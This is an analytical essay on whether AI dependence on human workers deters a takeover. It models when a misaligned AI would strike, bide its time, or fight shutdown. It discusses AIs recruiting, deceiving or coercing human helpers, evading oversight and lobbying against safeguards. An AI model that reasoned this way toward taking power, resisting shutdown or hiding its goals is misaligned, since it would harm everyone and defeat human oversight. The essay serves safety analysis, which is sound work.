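
A is the chance that a takeover today would succeed, and H is the chance that the AI's hardware would then survive without willing human labor. L is the chance that a later takeover would succeed and last. Q is the chance that nobody catches or replaces the AI before then. C is what the AI can expect from cooperating permanently, given that its developers may someday replace it.

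The following numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a takeover today has a 50 percent chance of success, but the hardware has only a 5 percent chance of surviving it. Attempting a takeover now is then worth 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the AI, compared with 0.2 for cooperating.

If dependence ends in ten years, the hardware's chance of surviving a takeover might rise to 90 percent, so L is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If people have a 5 percent chance each year of catching or replacing the AI, its chance of lasting ten years, Q, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Waiting is then worth L × Q, or about 0.27.

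If people enforce dependence indefinitely, the hardware's chance stays at 5 percent, and waiting is worth only 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.015.

| | Dependence ends in ten years | Dependence enforced indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Wait ten years | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| Cooperate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best choice for the AI | Wait | Cooperate |

The same workers in the same power plants can either deter an AI from a takeover or only delay it. For the first ten years, people might not be able to tell which is happening, because an AI that is waiting to take over behaves like one that is cooperating.

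A long enough delay can also deter a takeover. With a 5 percent yearly chance of being caught or replaced, the AI would rather cooperate than wait more than about 16 years. If the wait were ten years, a yearly chance of about 8 percent would be enough to deter it. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a shorter period of dependence.

The rule can deter a takeover even if it isn't certain to last. In this example, the AI should wait only if it thinks there is more than about a 73 percent chance that the rule will be gone in ten years. If cooperating were worth 0.1 instead of 0.2, that threshold would fall to about 33 percent. Because competition might easily wear such rules down, an AI could reasonably put the chance above 33 percent. It would also have a reason to lobby against the rule.

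If the value of cooperating fell below 0.025, perhaps because the developers planned to delete the AI the following month, the AI would do best to attempt a takeover at once. It would probably destroy itself by doing so, but everyone might be dead by the time its servers stopped.

In the model, an AI has one fixed goal and calculates its chances carefully. A real system may have muddled goals or misjudge its chances, and a chokepoint can't deter an AI that wrongly believes it can do without people.

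### The threat of shutdown can backfire

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would rather fight than risk being switched off. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it runs. People have a chance p of shutting it down in each period, and the AI values a reward in the next period at a fraction γ of the same reward now. Fighting always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown, but it has a one-time cost. The AI should fight if that cost is less than:

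γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, the AI would give up 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 periods of reward to be safe from shutdown. If people raise the chance of shutdown to 10 percent, it would give up about 90, so stricter oversight makes a misaligned AI more willing to fight.

In Saklakov's model, the AI either fights immediately or never does, because waiting can't improve its chances. Saklakov notes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could make the AI more capable or let it lose less by fighting. He also assumes that the AI can run forever after it wins, with nobody repairing it.

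To add human labor to the model, suppose that after a takeover, the AI's hardware has a 1 percent chance of failing for good in each period because workers refuse to maintain it. The AI has then exchanged one risk for another of the same size. Fighting is worth 49.25 periods of reward and cooperating 50.25, so the AI shouldn't fight even if it would suffer no losses in the conflict. If robots cut the chance of failure to 0.5 percent, fighting is again the better choice as long as those losses are below about 16 periods of reward.

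The difference between 49.25 and 50.25 is only 2 percent. Saklakov treats any difference under 5 percent as too small to rely on, because nobody could estimate an AI's incentives exactly. A sensible safeguard would leave a much wider margin.

Oversight and dependence work better together. Dependence makes an early strike unattractive but leaves an AI free to wait. Adding oversight makes waiting risky, which might push the AI to strike early if it did not also depend on people.

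### Ten years or fifty

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how long dependence will last without any rules. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In her January essay, *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought it might happen within five years.

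In the decision model, their forecasts lead to different behavior. The AI bides its time if the wait is ten years. If the wait is 50 years, waiting is worth only 0.45 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.035, so the AI cooperates even if nobody passes a law. If Lee is right, ordinary dependence may deter a takeover for several decades.

Cotra's shorter forecast depends on companies automating physical work and software at the same time. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. Such systems could use human labor to build robots for themselves. She thinks that within a year or two the robots might be able to make chips, repair the factories and gather the raw materials.

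The two also disagree about how many people a mostly automated AI industry would still need. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people doing the remaining tasks. Lee can't imagine so few people being enough, though he doesn't know whether the number would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

Her milestone is demanding. According to the essay in Planned Obsolescence, a self-sufficient AI population would have to find new materials as old ones ran out and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. An AI planning a takeover might settle for less, since it would need to survive only until it had learned to do the rest. In a later post, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the stage at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people. The deterrent probably starts to weaken around then, possibly years before AI would count as self-sufficient.

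An AI may also be able to do without factories. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades. If it happened sooner, a law reserving chip factory jobs for people would be useless, because the AI wouldn't need the chips.

Evidence about humanoid robots could narrow the disagreement between Lee and Cotra. Both would watch how many robots companies make and how well the robots work, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid increase in cheap, reliable robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if robots made no progress at handling small changes in their surroundings over the next couple of years.

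### Paying, deceiving or forcing people to work

An AI can get around its dependence on people by recruiting human helpers. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that AI systems could recruit allies with money, lies, threats or sincere promises to treat them well after the AIs win. These allies would rent servers and buy land, so the AIs' headquarters would legally belong to people, and the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger or respond to it.

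AI Impacts replies that an AI would need to win over all the people with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a small group it has picked. The strength of this reply depends on how many workers the AI needs. Suppose ten million people do this work today and 1 percent of them would willingly serve an AI. The AI would then have 100,000 helpers, far too few if it needs all ten million. If it needs only 10,000, it would have ten candidates for each job, although some would have the wrong skills or live in the wrong country.

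An AI might also have plenty of attention to give each worker. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level skills could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. With 300 million copies, the AI could assign 30 to each of ten million workers. Conversations with AI have already proved more persuasive than conversations with professional canvassers, though not on anything as serious as betraying humanity.

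Money is probably the most practical of these methods, because a worker doesn't have to be disloyal to accept a well-paid job. People building a robot factory for an AI might think they were working for an ordinary company. A limit on robot factories would be a better safeguard than the workers' consciences, because an inspector could enforce it without knowing who the real customer was.

### Taking control and leaving people alive

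The suicide argument applies to an AI that kills everyone, but an AI could also take over and keep its workers alive. Karnofsky counts it as defeat if people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt treats death and loss of control as separate questions. He guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25 percent of the time and would kill about half of all people on average. He argues that sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use, and that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a while. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader who shared many of his intuitions still put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

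An AI that needs workers has a practical reason to keep them alive, whether or not it cares about them. But it could force them to work, so dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom. In the decision model, forced labor would raise H, the chance that the hardware survives. If H rose from 5 percent to 60 percent, acting now would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than cooperating, and enforced dependence would no longer deter the AI. Acting now becomes the better choice for the AI once H passes 40 percent.

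Whether an AI could reach 40 percent depends on how well people can resist. Human rulers have run mines and plantations with forced labor. Skilled maintenance is harder to force, because a technician can do a repair badly and the supervisor may not find out until the machine fails. But an AI that understood the machine as well as the technician might notice at once.

A better reply is that such a takeover might not last. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Workers who can still stop the power stations have one such means, and they might use it years after the takeover if the AI hadn't replaced them by then.

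An AI also might not need force. Live Science makes this point with a satire in which AI systems plan to have people build their data centers, make their chips and mine their rare earths, which people are already doing.

### Who can hold out longer

People increasingly rely on AI too, so refusing to maintain it could hurt them. Cotra compares this mutual dependence to farming, where machinery is useless without farmers, but farmers' yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without it.

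She uses "parity" for the point at which removing AI from a sector would slow it more than removing all the people. A strike would become much less convincing after that, even though the AI still couldn't survive without people. Planned Obsolescence predicts that by the time removing people would increase output, every country would rely on a fully automated military.

A maintenance strike already looks like a weak threat to an AI. A data center without technicians would probably keep most of its servers running for months. Hospitals and payment systems that relied on those servers might be in trouble within days of a shutdown, so the public would probably want to give in long before the AI was in danger.

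Cutting the power avoids the long wait. People could also choose which servers to stop, for example by disconnecting the data centers that train new models and leaving hospital systems running. That would be harder if the same data centers ran both training and hospital systems. A company could move the two into separate buildings in advance. It would lose some flexibility, but its threat to disconnect an AI would be much more believable.

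Manual fallback helps for the same reason. A utility whose staff can run the grid by hand, perhaps with help from RAND's proposed reserve of critical workers, can hold out longer in a standoff. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that people can hand work to AI without losing control if they keep the power to decide and some way to replace the AI.

### Noticing the danger and acting together

If an AI killed everyone, it would lose its workers without anyone having to notice or decide anything, so deterrence is automatic. If it took control and left people alive, the workers would keep its machines running until they chose to stop. Deterrence would then depend on people recognizing what had happened and collectively refusing to work.

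Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover. But he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win. Until then, the AI systems would mostly behave, and occasional incidents wouldn't persuade the world to stop using them. They might even take over a company's servers while still appearing to its staff to work for the company.

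Coordinating a shutdown is difficult even when the danger is obvious. Suppose an AI runs at ten sites and each crew has a 90 percent chance of cutting the power when it should. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and it would be lower if the AI could tell every crew the same convincing lie. Nine successful crews would still eliminate most of the AI's computing power. Cold Takes also says that shutting down a few places with most of the servers would drastically reduce an AI's numbers, but suggests that the AI might prepare by spreading out.

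Governments can make the workers' task easier by deciding beforehand what would justify a shutdown and who may order one. An electrician could then act on an instruction from someone he knows, without having to judge an AI's intentions. Requiring human authorization also helps, since a permit officer who has doubts about a new robot factory can decline to sign.

None of this guarantees that people would refuse, but an AI can't rule out a refusal, and that uncertainty lowers its estimate of H.

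### What a delay is worth

If dependence only delays a takeover, the delay is valuable because researchers might use it to discover that an AI is misaligned and correct it. The chance that they manage this depends on how hard they try as well as how long they have:

| Length of delay | 2% chance of success each year | 10% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Three years | 5.9% | 27% |
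| Ten years | 18% | 65% |

In this example, three years of serious work are worth more than ten years of halfhearted work. If nobody works on the problem, the delay doesn't prevent the takeover, but it still has some value because it gives people a few more years of ordinary life.

The delays in the table match the range in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). His most ambitious plan (not the AI Futures Project's Plan A) would use strong international cooperation to gain ten years for safety work. Another would have the US government secure one to three years. A third relies on a leading company using its lead of two to nine months for safety work.

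Some plans gain time by slowing AI development or using up a company's lead over its rivals. Keeping people in power plants doesn't slow AI research in the same way, so the AI may become much more capable while researchers are still studying it. Ten years gained this way are probably worth less than ten years gained by pausing, and each year may be worth less than the one before as the AI gets better at hiding its goals.

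Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan, in their published safety plans, to have AI do much of the safety work. People would then have to decide how much of that work to check, since checking everything would slow it down and checking too little could give the AI the power to take over. A misaligned AI that helped test its successor might approve one that shared its goals.

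According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the same interview, recorded in October 2025, none of the companies had said what share of their AI's labor they would redirect to safety at the critical time. Without such a commitment, a company might use a ten-year delay mostly to build better products.

Discovering that an AI is misaligned is also dangerous. If an AI that has been waiting to take over learns of the discovery, it will expect to be shut down and gain nothing by waiting longer, so it may prefer even a takeover that would probably destroy its own hardware. Redwood Research suggests that impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals from people. Developers could promise not to delete an AI that admits to being misaligned, which would give it a reason to cooperate if it believed them. They should also be able to cut the power before the AI learns what they have found, which requires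 someone at the breaker whom they can reach without using a computer the AI can read.
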